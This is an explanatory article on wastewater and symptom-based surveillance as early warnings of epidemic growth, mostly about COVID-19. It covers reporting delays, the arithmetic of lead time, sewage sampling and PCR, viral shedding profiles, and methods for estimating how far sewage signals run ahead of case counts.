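# Wastewater and symptom-based surveillance as early signals of epidemic growth, and what could play that role for AI

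## Why case counts run late and what earlier warning is worth

Epidemic surveillance is the routine collection of data on a disease so that health authorities can judge how far it has spread and whether it is growing. The best-known measure is the number of confirmed cases, usually people with a positive laboratory test. Two other methods are used to detect growth earlier. Wastewater surveillance measures a pathogen's genetic material in sewage. Syndromic surveillance tracks symptoms and what people do about them before a diagnosis is confirmed, such as visiting an emergency department or searching the web about a lost sense of smell. Both expanded greatly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and much of the evidence on their timing comes from that disease.

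Incidence is the number of new infections per day, and prevalence is the number of people infected at a given time. The two can move in opposite directions. Just after incidence peaks, prevalence may still rise because new infections still outnumber recoveries. A leading indicator is a measurement that regularly changes before the outcome of interest does, and its lead time is the number of days between the two changes. Lead time depends on which outcome the signal is compared with. The same sewage data may change well before deaths do but at the same time as positive tests, and any signal looks earlier when it is compared with case counts that are reported late.

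### From infection to published case

Case counts run late partly because a newly infected person has no symptoms for a doctor or testing site to record during the incubation period, the time between infection and first symptoms. Harris (2022), in *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, puts this period at about 5 days for the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time of SARS-CoV-2* gives a longer pooled estimate of 6.5 days for that strain, falling to 4.6 for Delta and 3.6 for Omicron. Akhmetzhanov, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consolidating Estimates of the Incubation Period for Omicron Subvariants From the Literature*, estimated almost the same for Omicron, 3.7 days.

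On the shorter estimate, symptoms begin on 6 September. The patient then has to decide to get tested and find a test. *COVID-19 testing, timeliness and positivity from ICMR's laboratory surveillance network in India* reports a median of 2 days between symptoms and sampling, which would put our New Yorker's swab on 8 September. Laboratory analysis need not add much time. *One year of laboratory-based COVID-19 surveillance system in Belgium* records that from mid-November 2020 laboratories had 95% of results ready by the day after sampling. For late summer 2020, Harris found a mean gap of 3.3 days between the test and New York City's published tally. Only 4% of cases appeared on the day of the test, and 87% appeared within five days. The infection of 1 September would therefore appear in the published count around 11 September.

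*Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani, 2021) gives a typical lag of 5 to 10 days between symptoms and report for American cases, with some taking 30 days or more. The median was 8 days in November 2020, so with incubation added, the public learned of an ordinary case about two weeks after infection. In Britain in March 2020 the delay had a different cause, because people with symptoms were tested only if they later needed a hospital. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) adds the mean incubation period to the mean wait between symptoms and hospital, and gets at least 9 days in every place studied except Singapore, not counting the wait for a test result.

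COVID-19 also received unusual funding and attention. In the Philippines in 2023, *Optimizing surveillance post-pandemic* found that laboratory results for COVID-19 came back a median of 3 days after symptoms began, while reports of influenza-like illness took 14 days to reach regional health offices and reports of severe respiratory infection took 20. The delay also depends on how a case is reported. In one large American county, *Completeness and timeliness of notifiable disease reporting* found that automatic electronic laboratory reports arrived after 2.0 days on average and doctors' own reports after 10.5. Health departments can't shorten incubation, but a good part of the remaining delay is paperwork, and speeding that up shrinks the advantage of any early signal.

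Case counts arrive late and also miss many infections. Harris cites evidence that as many as 75% of infections went unreported during the Omicron wave. Pellis and colleagues point out that constant under-reporting does not change the exponential trend. If testing always catches one infection in four, the count still doubles whenever infections double. But the count becomes a misleading measure of growth when the share of infections reported changes, as it did when people began testing at home.

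If infections double every 3 days and cases are reported 10 days after infection, daily new infections are already about ten times what they were when today's reported cases were infected. The delay also makes turning points harder to identify. Goldwasser (2026), in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, notes that many widely used methods for estimating transmission ignore the delay, and that the resulting bias is worst around interventions, when officials most want to know whether they have worked.

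### What a day of warning is worth

Early in an outbreak incidence tends to rise by a constant proportion each day. If I(0) is incidence at the start, then after t days

I(t) = I(0) × e^(rt)

where r is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by r, or roughly 0.69/r. Pellis and colleagues estimated r at about 0.24 per day for Britain in mid-March 2020, which gives a doubling time of just under 3 days. Their average across European countries was also just under 3 days, with a range from 2.2 to 4.3. Much of the early published literature had put it at 5 to 7.

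Public discussion mostly used the basic reproduction number, R0, which is how many people one infected person goes on to infect when nobody is immune and no controls are in place. R0 does not include how long each round of infection takes. Pellis and colleagues show that an R0 of 2.2 fits an epidemic that doubles every 7.4 days or every 3.5 days, depending on assumptions about when people are infectious. Estimating the value of early warning therefore requires the growth rate, r.

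If incidence is growing exponentially at rate r and a health authority introduces a measure on day t, a signal that comes L days sooner would let it introduce the same measure on day t − L. Incidence would then be I(0) × e^(r(t − L)) instead of I(0) × e^(rt), which is lower by a factor of e^(rL). This factor also equals 2 raised to the power of L divided by the doubling time, which is easier to work out mentally. The total number of people infected so far would be lower by very nearly the same factor, because the running total stays roughly proportional to the latest daily figure during exponential growth.

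Suppose the authority gets six days of lead. If infections double every 3 days (r = 0.231), they double twice in that time, so the authority acts when infections are lower by a factor of 4 than they would be without the lead. If infections double every 14 days (r = 0.0495), the factor is about 1.35, a reduction of roughly a quarter. Losing days of lead also matters more in the fast epidemic. Halving the lead to three days reduces the factor from 4 to 2 in the fast epidemic and from 1.35 to 1.16 in the slow one.

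The formula assumes that the growth rate stays constant over those L days and that people act on the signal at once, as strongly as they would have later. Models of England's first wave give some idea of how well these assumptions hold. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* simulated social distancing and lockdown one week earlier, which reduced the number of cases confirmed by 1 June from 158,339 to 40,947, a factor of 3.9. Starting two weeks earlier reduced it to 10,494, a factor of 15. The second factor is almost exactly the square of the first, as expected with exponential growth. The implied doubling time is about 3.6 days.

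Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, found a smaller effect from locking down a week earlier. They estimated that it would have cut first-wave deaths in England from 48,600 to 25,600, a factor of 1.9, and that a week's delay would have raised them to 132,800. Their estimate is for deaths and the other model's is for cases, but the results probably differ mainly because they changed only the date of the lockdown. The government had begun asking people with symptoms to stay at home on 12 March, so growth may already have been slowing when the lockdown began on 23 March. When milder measures are already slowing growth, the formula should use the reduced r.

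These estimates have since been debated publicly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* states that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant approximately 23,000 fewer deaths in England, and it lists inadequate surveillance among the reasons why ministers did not grasp how far the virus had spread. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected, in an analysis covered in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. They are right that the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval that Knock and colleagues give for deaths under the earlier lockdown runs from 15,900 to 38,400, which implies that between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives would have been saved. Even the low end is a large benefit from acting one week earlier, though Knock and colleagues also warn that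 an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave.

Faster information can also make restrictions lighter. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated a policy that automatically tightens and loosens restrictions as measured infections rise and fall. Cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to 2 reduced cumulative cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%. Governments react more slowly than the simulated policy, so the real reduction in cases would probably be smaller than 80%.

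### Two older ideas

Sewage testing for viruses grew out of efforts to track polio. Most people who catch poliovirus never fall visibly ill but still excrete the virus, so the paralysed patients whom doctors see are a small fraction of those infected. In the 1940s researchers looked for poliovirus in the sewage of New York, Chicago and other cities. Russia had a systematic programme by 1996, and the World Health Organization regards the method as an important tool, especially where ordinary surveillance is weak. Chemists applied the same idea to drugs, and in 2005 a team reported measuring cocaine and its breakdown product in the River Po in Italy. COVID-19 made sewage monitoring common, and by 2026 it had reached more than 4,600 sites in 72 countries.

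Doctors had reported influenza-like illness to health authorities for decades, but symptom monitoring expanded after the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Inhaled anthrax looks like flu at first, and treatment works far better early, so American officials wanted to notice an odd cluster of fevers and coughs before laboratory tests could identify the cause. They used records kept for other purposes, such as emergency calls, pharmacy sales and school absences. Systems based on web searches came later. The health researcher Gunther Eysenbach began work on one in 2004, and Google launched Flu Trends in 2008. By then ordinary influenza had become a more common target than bioterrorism.

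### True warnings and false alarms

An early signal is of little use if it often gives false alarms. In a hypothetical example, twenty towns test their sewage for fifty weeks, giving 1,000 town-weeks, and infections are rising in 100 of them.

| | Infections rising | Infections not rising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No warning | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

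Sensitivity is the share of real rises that set off a warning, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of quiet weeks that pass without a warning, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are correct, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. An official who has just received a warning cares about this last figure. The other 90 warnings are false alarms.

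Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common real rises are. If infections rise in only 10 of the 1,000 town-weeks, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity gives 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so about 7% of warnings are right. A signal that was useful in a winter of repeated waves can therefore give mostly false warnings in a quiet year, even if nothing changes in the laboratory.

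Lowering the threshold for a warning lengthens the lead time but also produces more false alarms, so a published lead time can't be properly judged without the false-alarm rate. The table also depends on knowing when infections were really rising, which in practice is often judged by case counts. If few people are getting tested, a real rise that wastewater monitoring detected correctly may never appear in the case counts, and an evaluator will score it as a false alarm.

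### Leads in hindsight and leads on the day

Most studies of early signals begin after the wave is over. Researchers shift the complete sewage curve along the complete case curve until the two match, then take the size of the shift as the lead. The result depends on which dates they use. The US National Academies' *Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2023) gives an example from work by Jordan Peccia and colleagues in early 2020. Sewage samples showed no lead when dated against the day patients gave their specimens, but a lead of 6 to 8 days when dated against the day health officials received the case reports. The entire lead therefore came from delays in case reporting.

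Even that second figure overstates the warning sewage gives, because it counts from when the sample is collected. The sample still has to reach a laboratory, and the National Academies found that measurement and publication took from a day to weeks. The real-time lead equals the hindsight lead between sampling dates, plus the reporting delay for cases, minus the reporting delay for sewage. If the hindsight lead is zero and results take 7 days for cases and 3 days for sewage, officials gain 4 days. If the sewage results take 10 days instead, the case counts arrive 3 days earlier.

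Recent case counts are also revised upward as late results arrive. On 26 September 2020, New York City's chart showed 456 cases diagnosed on the 21st but only 11 on the 26th, because most of the latest results had not come in yet. The city's website warned that recent figures were incomplete, and Harris used past reporting delays to estimate the missing cases. In the past, 87% of cases had come in within five days, so Harris divided 456 by 0.87 to get 524 for the 21st. The final count was 513. The same method gave 269 for the 26th. The September surge is obvious to a researcher who plots the complete data in November, but an official looking at the raw chart on the 26th saw a steep fall in cases.

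Harris's correction also sets a higher standard for early signals. Because calculation can correct part of the delay in case counts, a sewage reading should be compared with a corrected count. To make that comparison fairly, a researcher has to know what each data set looked like at the time. Jahja and colleagues used archived versions of American case and symptom data for this purpose. For every date between October 2020 and June 2021, they gave their models only the figures available on that date, then scored the estimates against data from the end of August 2021.

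## How infections become a measurement in sewage

An infection can show up in sewage even if the infected person never gets tested. The person has to shed some of the pathogen's genetic material, the sewer has to carry it to a sampling point, and a laboratory has to find it among everything else in the water. Each step affects the measurement. Shedding can also go on for weeks, which makes it harder to tell when the infections behind a reading began.

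### From the toilet to the treatment plant

Many people infected with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, pass fragments of its genetic material, RNA, in their stool. Saliva, sputum and urine usually add less. Each sample comes from a catchment, the area and population whose sewage reaches the sampling point, which may be a single dormitory or a whole city. Water from showers, factories and, in many sewers, rain dilutes the fragments, so the same number of infections gives a lower concentration on a wet day.

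Some of the RNA also breaks down on the way. *Decay of enveloped SARS-CoV-2 and non-enveloped PMMoV RNA in raw sewage* found losses of about 9% a day at 4°C and 23% a day at 20°C (rates of 0.094 and 0.261 per day) in sewage from University of Tennessee dormitories. *Sewer transport conditions* found no decay over 35 hours in simulated moving sewage, but a significant loss by the second day where solids had settled. Microbes probably cause most of the decay, according to the experiments in *Environmental and microbial factors shaping SARS-CoV-2 RNA decay in wastewater*. *Mechanistic modelling of in-sewer viral fate and transport of SARS-CoV-2*, which models Winnipeg's sewers, also accounts for RNA sticking to the slime on pipe walls and for solids settling and later washing loose. These processes would make some RNA arrive late.

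These losses are modest if sewage reaches the plant within a day. A constant loss doesn't distort the trend, just as constant under-reporting of cases doesn't. A loss that varies with the weather is a bigger problem because it can look like a change in infections.

### Taking a sample

The simplest method is a grab sample, a single bottle filled at one moment. A composite sample mixes many small portions collected over a longer period, usually 24 hours. At the University of Notre Dame in the autumn of 2020, an automatic sampler drew 50 millilitres every hour from the manhole that received all the campus sewage, except when it broke down in early September. Some samplers instead draw in proportion to the flow, so the busy morning counts for more than the middle of the night.

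Studies disagree about how much the choice between composite and grab samples matters. *Wastewater-based Epidemiology for COVID-19 Surveillance and Beyond* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites work in southern Nevada where composite samples had ten times the concentration of early-morning grab samples, and work in Brazil that found no significant difference. The Brazilian composites agreed best with grab samples taken between 8 and 10 a.m., so the hour may explain part of the disagreement. A grab sample is quick and needs little equipment, but in a small catchment it can easily miss the few people shedding.

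Passive samplers are a cheaper way to cover a long period. They sit in the sewage and collect material as it flows past, and they work well in manholes and at remote sites. But the amount they collect depends partly on the flow, so it is harder to convert into a concentration. Some programmes test the sludge that settles out early in treatment instead of raw sewage. The virus is more concentrated in sludge, but sludge samples can only be used to measure the plant's catchment as a whole.

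### Concentration and PCR

Raw sewage usually contains so little viral RNA that laboratories have to concentrate it. The Notre Dame team passed 100 millilitres through a membrane that captures virus particles, shook the captured material with beads to break it up, and extracted the RNA. Other laboratories use chemicals that make the virus clump together, or force the water through very fine filters. Many laboratories remove solids first, which may discard some of the SARS-CoV-2 RNA because it tends to stick to them.

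To find out how much virus they have lost, laboratories add a known quantity of a similar virus at the start and measure how much remains at the end. Notre Dame used a cattle virus whose recovery in earlier tests on municipal sewage averaged only 4%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Correcting for a 4% recovery means multiplying the measured concentration by 25, so a small error in the recovery estimate causes a large error in the result.

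The measurement relies on the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. PCR copies DNA, so an enzyme first makes a DNA version of the viral RNA. The mixture then goes through repeated cycles of heating and cooling. Heat separates the two DNA strands. As the mixture cools, short pieces of DNA called primers attach at the ends of the chosen stretch, and another enzyme builds a matching strand for each. Each cycle ideally doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles turn one copy into about a billion.

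Quantitative PCR tracks a fluorescent signal and records the cycle at which it crosses a threshold. A sample that crosses one cycle sooner started with about twice as much RNA, and one that crosses 3.3 cycles sooner started with about ten times as much.

Digital PCR divides the sample among thousands of droplets or chambers and counts how many contain the target at the end of the reaction. Some droplets hold more than one copy, so the laboratory must correct the count. If a share p of droplets is positive, the average number of copies per droplet is −ln(1 − p). With 2,000 positive droplets out of 20,000, the average is 0.105 and the total is about 2,107 copies. Both methods detect fragments as readily as whole virus, so a positive result doesn't mean that the sewage is infectious.

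### Adjusting for water and for people

PCR measures a concentration, which depends on how much water was in the sewer. Normalisation adjusts it for dilution and for the amount of human waste in the sample. The most direct method is to multiply the concentration by the day's flow. This gives the load, which is the number of gene copies passing the sampling point per day. If rain doubles the flow and halves the concentration, the load stays the same.

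At the peak of the COVID-19 wave of winter 2023/24, wastewater flow was above its seasonal average in Zurich and below it in Lugano. Lison, McLeod and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time estimation of pathogen transmission dynamics from wastewater*, found that assuming a constant flow made the wave look too small in Zurich and too large in Lugano. A plant's average flow can't replace daily figures. Palacio, Ensor and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Disease Transmission Dynamics Using Wastewater Data and Population-Weighted Distance*, multiplied weekly concentrations in Houston by each plant's median flow. This accounts for differences in size between plants but doesn't correct for the extra flow in a wet week.

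Another way to correct for dilution is to divide the SARS-CoV-2 concentration by that of something people excrete all the time. The usual choice is pepper mild mottle virus (PMMoV), which infects pepper plants and passes through people who eat peppers. Rain dilutes both viruses equally, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio can also correct for some of the loss in the laboratory if both viruses are lost at the same rate.

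Liu, Sablon and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal fecal shedding of SARS-CoV-2, pepper mild mottle virus*, found PMMoV in 154 of 155 stool samples from COVID-19 patients, but the amount ranged from 790 copies per dry gram to 3.5 billion. These differences should largely average out in a city, but in a dormitory, what one person ate could noticeably shift the ratio. Liu and colleagues suggest using human mitochondrial DNA instead, which was in every sample and varied less. Temperature can also affect the ratio. In the Tennessee experiment, warmth sped up the decay of SARS-CoV-2 RNA but not of PMMoV RNA, so the ratio could drift down in summer without any fall in infections.

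Researchers can also use chemical markers to estimate how many people contributed to the sewage. *Estimating actual SARS-CoV-2 infections from secondary data* (Rauch, Schenk and colleagues, 2024) used ammonium for this in Austria's national data.

### From a concentration to a number of people

The load at the sampling point should equal what infected people shed, minus losses. This gives a mass-balance formula:

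C × Q = P × S × f

C is the concentration in gene copies per litre and Q the flow in litres per day. P is the number of infected people in the catchment, S the average number of copies each sheds per day, and f the share of those copies that survives to be measured. Solving for P gives

P = (C × Q) / (S × f)

and dividing by the catchment's population, N, gives the share of residents infected.

S is difficult to estimate. An invented town of 100,000 people with a flow of 20 million litres a day and a concentration of 10,000 copies per litre has a load of 200 billion copies a day. A person produces about 29 grams of dry stool daily. In one set of American patients, the median positive sample held 4.8 million copies per dry gram. If everyone who was shedding did so at that rate and nothing was lost, about 1,400 residents would be shedding. Under the same assumptions, the median in Liu and colleagues'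 samples, 108,000 copies per dry gram, gives about 64,000 residents. Neither estimate is reliable, because the formula needs the mean, which a few very heavy shedders can push far above the median.

Rauch and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating S × f as a single number, chosen to fit Austrian surveys of how many people were actually infected. One survey found 3.1% of the population infected in mid-November 2020. Without a survey like that, sewage is much better at showing relative change in infections than their number, because relative change doesn't depend on the values of S and f as long as they stay constant.

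A new variant can change S. *Estimated transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants from wastewater are unbiased and robust* tested the effect of this with simulations and Swiss data, and found that differences in shedding between variants only briefly disturb estimates of how many people each infected person infects. Once the new variant has taken over, S is constant again, at a new level.

### How long people shed

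The formula treats all infected people alike, but someone infected yesterday sheds much less than someone infected last week. To work out when the infections behind a reading took place, researchers need to know how shedding changes over the course of an infection.

The broadest summary is *Frequency, dynamics, and duration of faecal shedding in SARS-CoV-2-infected individuals* (Abunijela, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. It reviewed 33 studies that began collecting stool in the first week of symptoms and took at least three samples from most participants. Among 1,847 patients pooled from 32 of the studies, 54% had detectable virus in their stool, though individual studies ranged from 18% to 100%. Half of those who shed virus were still positive 22 days after symptoms began. The amount of virus in stool peaked between days 3 and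 9.

The last two figures are based on less evidence than the first. The 22-day estimate comes from a curve fitted to 466 samples from five studies, and none of the samples was taken after day 21. The range for the peak comes from only three studies. Most patients fell ill in 2020 or 2021 while unvaccinated, and many were in hospital.

*Longitudinal and quantitative fecal shedding dynamics of SARS-CoV-2, pepper mild mottle virus* (Arts, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) is one of the studies behind both figures and the source of the higher median in the example of the town. It followed 48 people, few of them vaccinated, for about a month and collected 382 stool samples. The share of samples that tested positive fell from 86% on days 2 and 3 of symptoms to 10% on day 28. Each person's highest reading fell somewhere between 34 and 2.8 million copies per milligram of dry stool, and came anywhere from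 day 2 to day 27.

Later studies mostly found shorter shedding. In *SARS-CoV-2 Fecal Shedding Dynamics Among People with Symptomatic COVID-19*, Hink, Parrish and colleagues (2025) studied people in St. Louis in 2023 and 2024, 96% of whom reported having been vaccinated. They detected the virus in 88% of first stool samples, typically taken 3.5 days after symptoms began. A week later they detected it in 40%, and after that only occasionally. They tested full sets of samples from only 25 people.

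*Temporal dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 shedding in feces and saliva* (Kellingray, Savva and colleagues, 2025) found the virus in only 20 of 357 stool samples from 98 people in Norfolk, England, most of them vaccinated. The median participant gave a first sample 13 days after testing positive. Only four samples were known to come from the first week, and three of those were positive. The study probably missed most of the shedding, so it does not necessarily contradict the German review, though it does suggest that little shedding was left by the third week. Collection may also explain some of the low figures in Liu and colleagues' study, where outpatients sent their samples by post and 7% were positive, compared with 48% of inpatients' samples.

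The definition of duration also matters. *Temporal Dynamics and (Para)Clinical Factors Associated With (Long) Viral RNA Shedding* found the virus in the stool of 164 of 225 people who were not in hospital, with a median shedding duration of 7 days. Leaving out people with a single positive sample raised the median to 20 days. An estimate of 22 days is probably too high for a vaccinated population. It also measures how long the virus stays detectable, and someone can test positive on day 22 while adding very little virus to the sewage.

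These studies measure time from the first symptom or the first positive test, but an early-warning system needs to measure it from infection. *Inferring SARS-CoV-2 RNA shedding into wastewater relative to the time of infection* (Cavany, Bivins and colleagues, 2022) did this with the Notre Dame data. It used the dates on which cases were reported to estimate when students had been infected, then looked for the shedding pattern that best reproduced the daily RNA measurements in the sewage. Shedding peaked about 6 days after infection (95% interval 4 to 8 days) and then declined slowly. On average, 77% of shedding came after the incubation period.

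That peak is earlier than the one in the German review, which falls on days 3 to 9 of symptoms, or 8 to 14 days after infection if the incubation period is about 5 days. Saliva and sputum also enter sewage and could make the peak earlier, because virus levels in the nose and throat peak before those in stool. But Cavany and colleagues assumed that students waited 2 days for a test, and their model fitted better with a wait of 5 days, which would put the peak later. The estimate of six days is therefore more likely to be too early than too late.

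### Why sewage follows growth faster than decline

A single day's load combines RNA from people infected on many different days. Lison and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of past incidence, an approach that *Evaluation and estimation of epidemic trajectories for SARS-CoV-2* traces to Jana Huisman and colleagues:

Load(t) = μ × [w(0) × I(t) + w(1) × I(t − 1) + w(2) × I(t − 2) + …]

I(t) is again incidence on day t, and μ is the total number of detectable copies that one infection contributes over its whole course. The weights w(0), w(1) and so on make up the shedding profile. Each weight is the share of that total shed on a given day after infection, and the weights add up to 1. If 7% of shedding happens on day 6, 1,000 infections from six days ago add as much RNA today as 70 infections would over their whole course.

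While infections are growing, much of the RNA in sewage comes from recently infected people, because they outnumber those infected earlier. Once infections are falling, the people infected earlier are the larger group, and many of them are still shedding RNA.

A gamma distribution, a skewed curve that rises quickly and tails off slowly, makes the difference easy to calculate. Let its mean be m days and let k be its shape, which controls how spread out it is. If incidence changes exponentially at rate r, the weighted sum is proportional to I(t) × (1 + rm/k)^(−k). That equals incidence on an earlier day, and the gap between the two days is

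lag = (k/r) × ln(1 + rm/k)

An invented shedding profile with a mean of 12 days and a shape of 2 can serve as an example. It peaks on day 6, as at Notre Dame, and its mean is within the range of 8.0 to 17.7 days that Lison and colleagues allow for SARS-CoV-2. If infections grow at r = 0.1, doubling about every 7 days, the load lags incidence by 9.4 days. If they shrink at r = −0.05, halving about every 14 days, the lag is 14.3 days. Infections from the past week contribute 56% of the RNA in the growing epidemic, compared with 20% in the shrinking one.

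Turning points show the same asymmetry. With this profile, if the growth rate of infections has long been 0.1 and abruptly falls to −0.05, the load keeps rising for almost 12 days after infections peak. If the growth rate instead changes from −0.05 to 0.1, the load starts to rise after about 8 days. Even if new infections stopped completely after a long steady period, the load would still be at half its old level 10 days later.

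Cavany and colleagues warn that if infections settle at a high level after an outbreak, RNA concentrations in sewage may keep rising for several weeks after case numbers have fallen. They conclude that sewage surveillance is most useful where clinical testing is slow or scarce, or where there has been little recent transmission, since few older infections then mask the new ones.

The asymmetry shrinks when shedding is brief. For influenza A, Lison and colleagues use a shedding profile with a mean of 2.1 to 2.9 days. With a mean of 2.5 days and the same shape and growth rates as before, the lag is 2.4 days in growth and 2.6 days in decline. These figures rely on nasal samples because hardly anyone has measured how influenza virus gets into sewage.

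## How far wastewater runs ahead of cases and hospital admissions

How much warning wastewater gives depends on how quickly infected people shed viral RNA, how long they take to appear in case counts, and how long laboratories take to test samples and publish the results. Early COVID-19 studies found that wastewater led reported cases by zero to three weeks. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted and how.

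### Three delays

The lead that an official can use is

lead = A − B − C

where A is the time from infection to a published case, B the time from infection to the signal in the sewer, and C the time from sampling to a published sewage result. Studies that date each sewage result by the day of sampling leave out C.

In November 2020 a typical American case became public about 13 days after infection, with 5 days for incubation and 8 for testing and reporting. Suppose the RNA load trails infections by 7 days. The shedding formula gives roughly that lag if infections double every 7 days and shedding has a mean of 8 days, the low end of the range that Lison and colleagues allow. A retrospective study would then report a lead of 6 days. But if collecting a 24-hour composite sample takes 1 day, shipping 1, laboratory work 2 and publication 1, then C is 5 days and the real-time lead is only 1 day.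 With weekly sampling, a rise that begins at a random moment also waits 3.5 days on average for the next sample, so on average it would appear in case counts first.

A five-day turnaround is slow for a good laboratory. *High-Frequency, High-Throughput Quantification of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Settled Solids* describes daily sampling at eight treatment plants in Northern California, with results posted on a website within 24 hours. With that turnaround, the six-day lead in the example would shrink only to five days.

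Bibby, Bivins and colleagues (2021), in *Making waves*, calculated how far wastewater results could lead clinical results if everyone with symptoms were tested immediately. They assumed that the virus first appears in stool between 2 days before symptoms and 3 days after, that wastewater results take 1 to 3 days from excretion, and that clinical results take 0 to 3 days from the first symptom. Under these assumptions, wastewater results could arrive anywhere from 4 days before clinical results (2 + 3 − 1) to 6 days after them (3 + 3 − 0).

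The evidence for the shedding range came partly from African green monkeys infected through the nose. Only two of twelve had virus in their stool before they had a fever, and the gap was about a day. None had it in their stool before it appeared in the nose. The calculation overstates wastewater's lead by starting from the first detectable shedding, because most of the virus in a city's sewage comes from later shedding. It also assumes that everyone is tested on the day they fall ill, which few places have ever done. Where people wait for tests or never get them, A grows and so does the lead.

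Olesen, Imakaev and Duvallet (2021), in *Making Waves*, argued that the lead time of sewage data depends on what the data are for. All three worked for Biobot Analytics, a company that tests sewage, so they had little commercial reason to understate the lead. If officials want to know whether a dormitory has any infections, the lead is the time between detecting the virus in its sewage and diagnosing someone there. If they want to follow a city's trend, it is how far the sewage curve runs ahead of the clinical one. If they want to catch a burst of infections after Thanksgiving, it is how much sooner sewage sets off an alarm, which nobody had measured rigorously. Case counts are a poor standard for measuring that lead because testing changes over a holiday, and a weekly average smooths away the burst.

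Olesen and colleagues suspect that, for following a trend, a few days' notice matters less than a second, independent measurement of whether infections are rising. They also point out that the wastewater and case curves would not line up even without measurement error. The case curve is both delayed and more spread out, because people who are shedding virus today will enter the case count at different times, and some never will.

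### How researchers measure the gap

The most common way to estimate the lead is a shifted correlation. Researchers pair each day's sewage reading with the case count h days later, calculate the correlation, and repeat this for different values of h. They take the h with the highest correlation as the lead. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order. Since most plants take samples only once or twice a week, researchers usually interpolate, filling in the missing days with a line or curve through the measured points.

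A simpler method is to smooth both curves and count the days between their peaks. This uses very little of the data, but the result is easy to check by eye.

Change-point methods look for the moment when a series starts to behave differently. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score Z and updates it with each new value y:

Z(new) = max(0, Z(old) + ln[f1(y) / f0(y)])

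Here f0(y) is how likely the value y would be in a quiet period, and f1(y) is how likely it would be during a wave. Values typical of a wave raise the score, and the method triggers an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The lead is the number of days between the sewage alarm and the case alarm.

The lead time a study reports can depend as much on its method and choice of outcome as on the sewage. Olesen and colleagues list eight early studies with leads from 0 to 14 days. The 14-day figure, from Gandhinagar in India, and an 8-day figure from Paris were both judged by eye from the curves. In upstate New York, one set of samples led active cases by 3 days and new cases by 6.

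### Why steady growth hides the lead

Suppose cases grow exponentially at rate r and the sewage load runs L days ahead of them. Let k be the number of RNA copies in the day's sewage for each reported case. Then

Load(t) = k × Cases(t + L) = k × e^(rL) × Cases(t)

A researcher with data only from the growth phase can measure the product k × e^(rL) but can't separate k from the lead, L. Suppose infections double every 7 days, and the load is 200 billion copies on a day with 100 reported cases, or 2 billion per case. A k of 2 billion with no lead and a k of 1 billion with a 7-day lead fit these data equally well. On a logarithmic chart, the load and the case count are parallel straight lines, so sliding one sideways has the same effect as moving it up or down.

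Correlation doesn't solve the problem because it ignores scale, so two pure exponentials with the same growth rate correlate perfectly at every time shift. Knowing k would solve it, but k depends on how much RNA people shed, how much of it survives and what share of infections gets reported. Using k from an earlier wave is risky because if the share of infections reported has since halved, the lead in this example will look 7 days longer than it is.

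The date of a turning point doesn't depend on the scale of measurement, so almost all the evidence for a lead comes from the days when the curves turn. A study with several hundred samples may contain only a handful of turning points. Peaks are the easiest to find but not the best guide to early warning. With the invented 12-day shedding profile used earlier, the wastewater load turned almost 12 days after a peak in infections but only about 8 days after a low point. A lead measured at peaks would then understate the lead at the start of a wave by about 4 days, provided case reporting is equally slow at both.

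In real data, the correlation often changes little from one lag to the next. *Wastewater-based epidemiology surveillance as an early warning system for SARS-CoV-2 in Indonesia* reports correlations between one viral gene in manhole samples and new cases of 0.81 with no lag, 0.78 with a one-week lag and 0.75 with a two-week lag. In samples from passive samplers, the correlations were 0.76, 0.78 and 0.67, so the lag with the highest correlation moved from zero to one week. Olesen and colleagues found that the correlation varied similarly little with lag in Boston's data.

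### Sewage against positive tests

One of the first and most cited results came from New Haven, Connecticut. Peccia, Zulli and Brackney, with colleagues at Yale and elsewhere, measured RNA in sludge sampled daily from 19 March 2020 at a plant serving about 200,000 people. Their first analysis, released that May, found that RNA led published test totals by seven days and hospital admissions by three. The smoothed RNA curve peaked on 9 April, admissions on 12 April and published cases on 16 April. People usually fall ill some days before they need a hospital, so slow reporting probably explains why published cases peaked four days after admissions.

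*Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics*, the final study, ran to 1 June. Wastewater led reported cases almost entirely because case reporting was slow. When cases were dated by the day of the swab, wastewater was only 0 to 2 days ahead. Even this lead assumes that wastewater results are ready on the day of sampling, whereas the team had stored its sludge in a freezer at −80°C. The result gives little support to the idea that RNA reaches the sewer long before people get tested.

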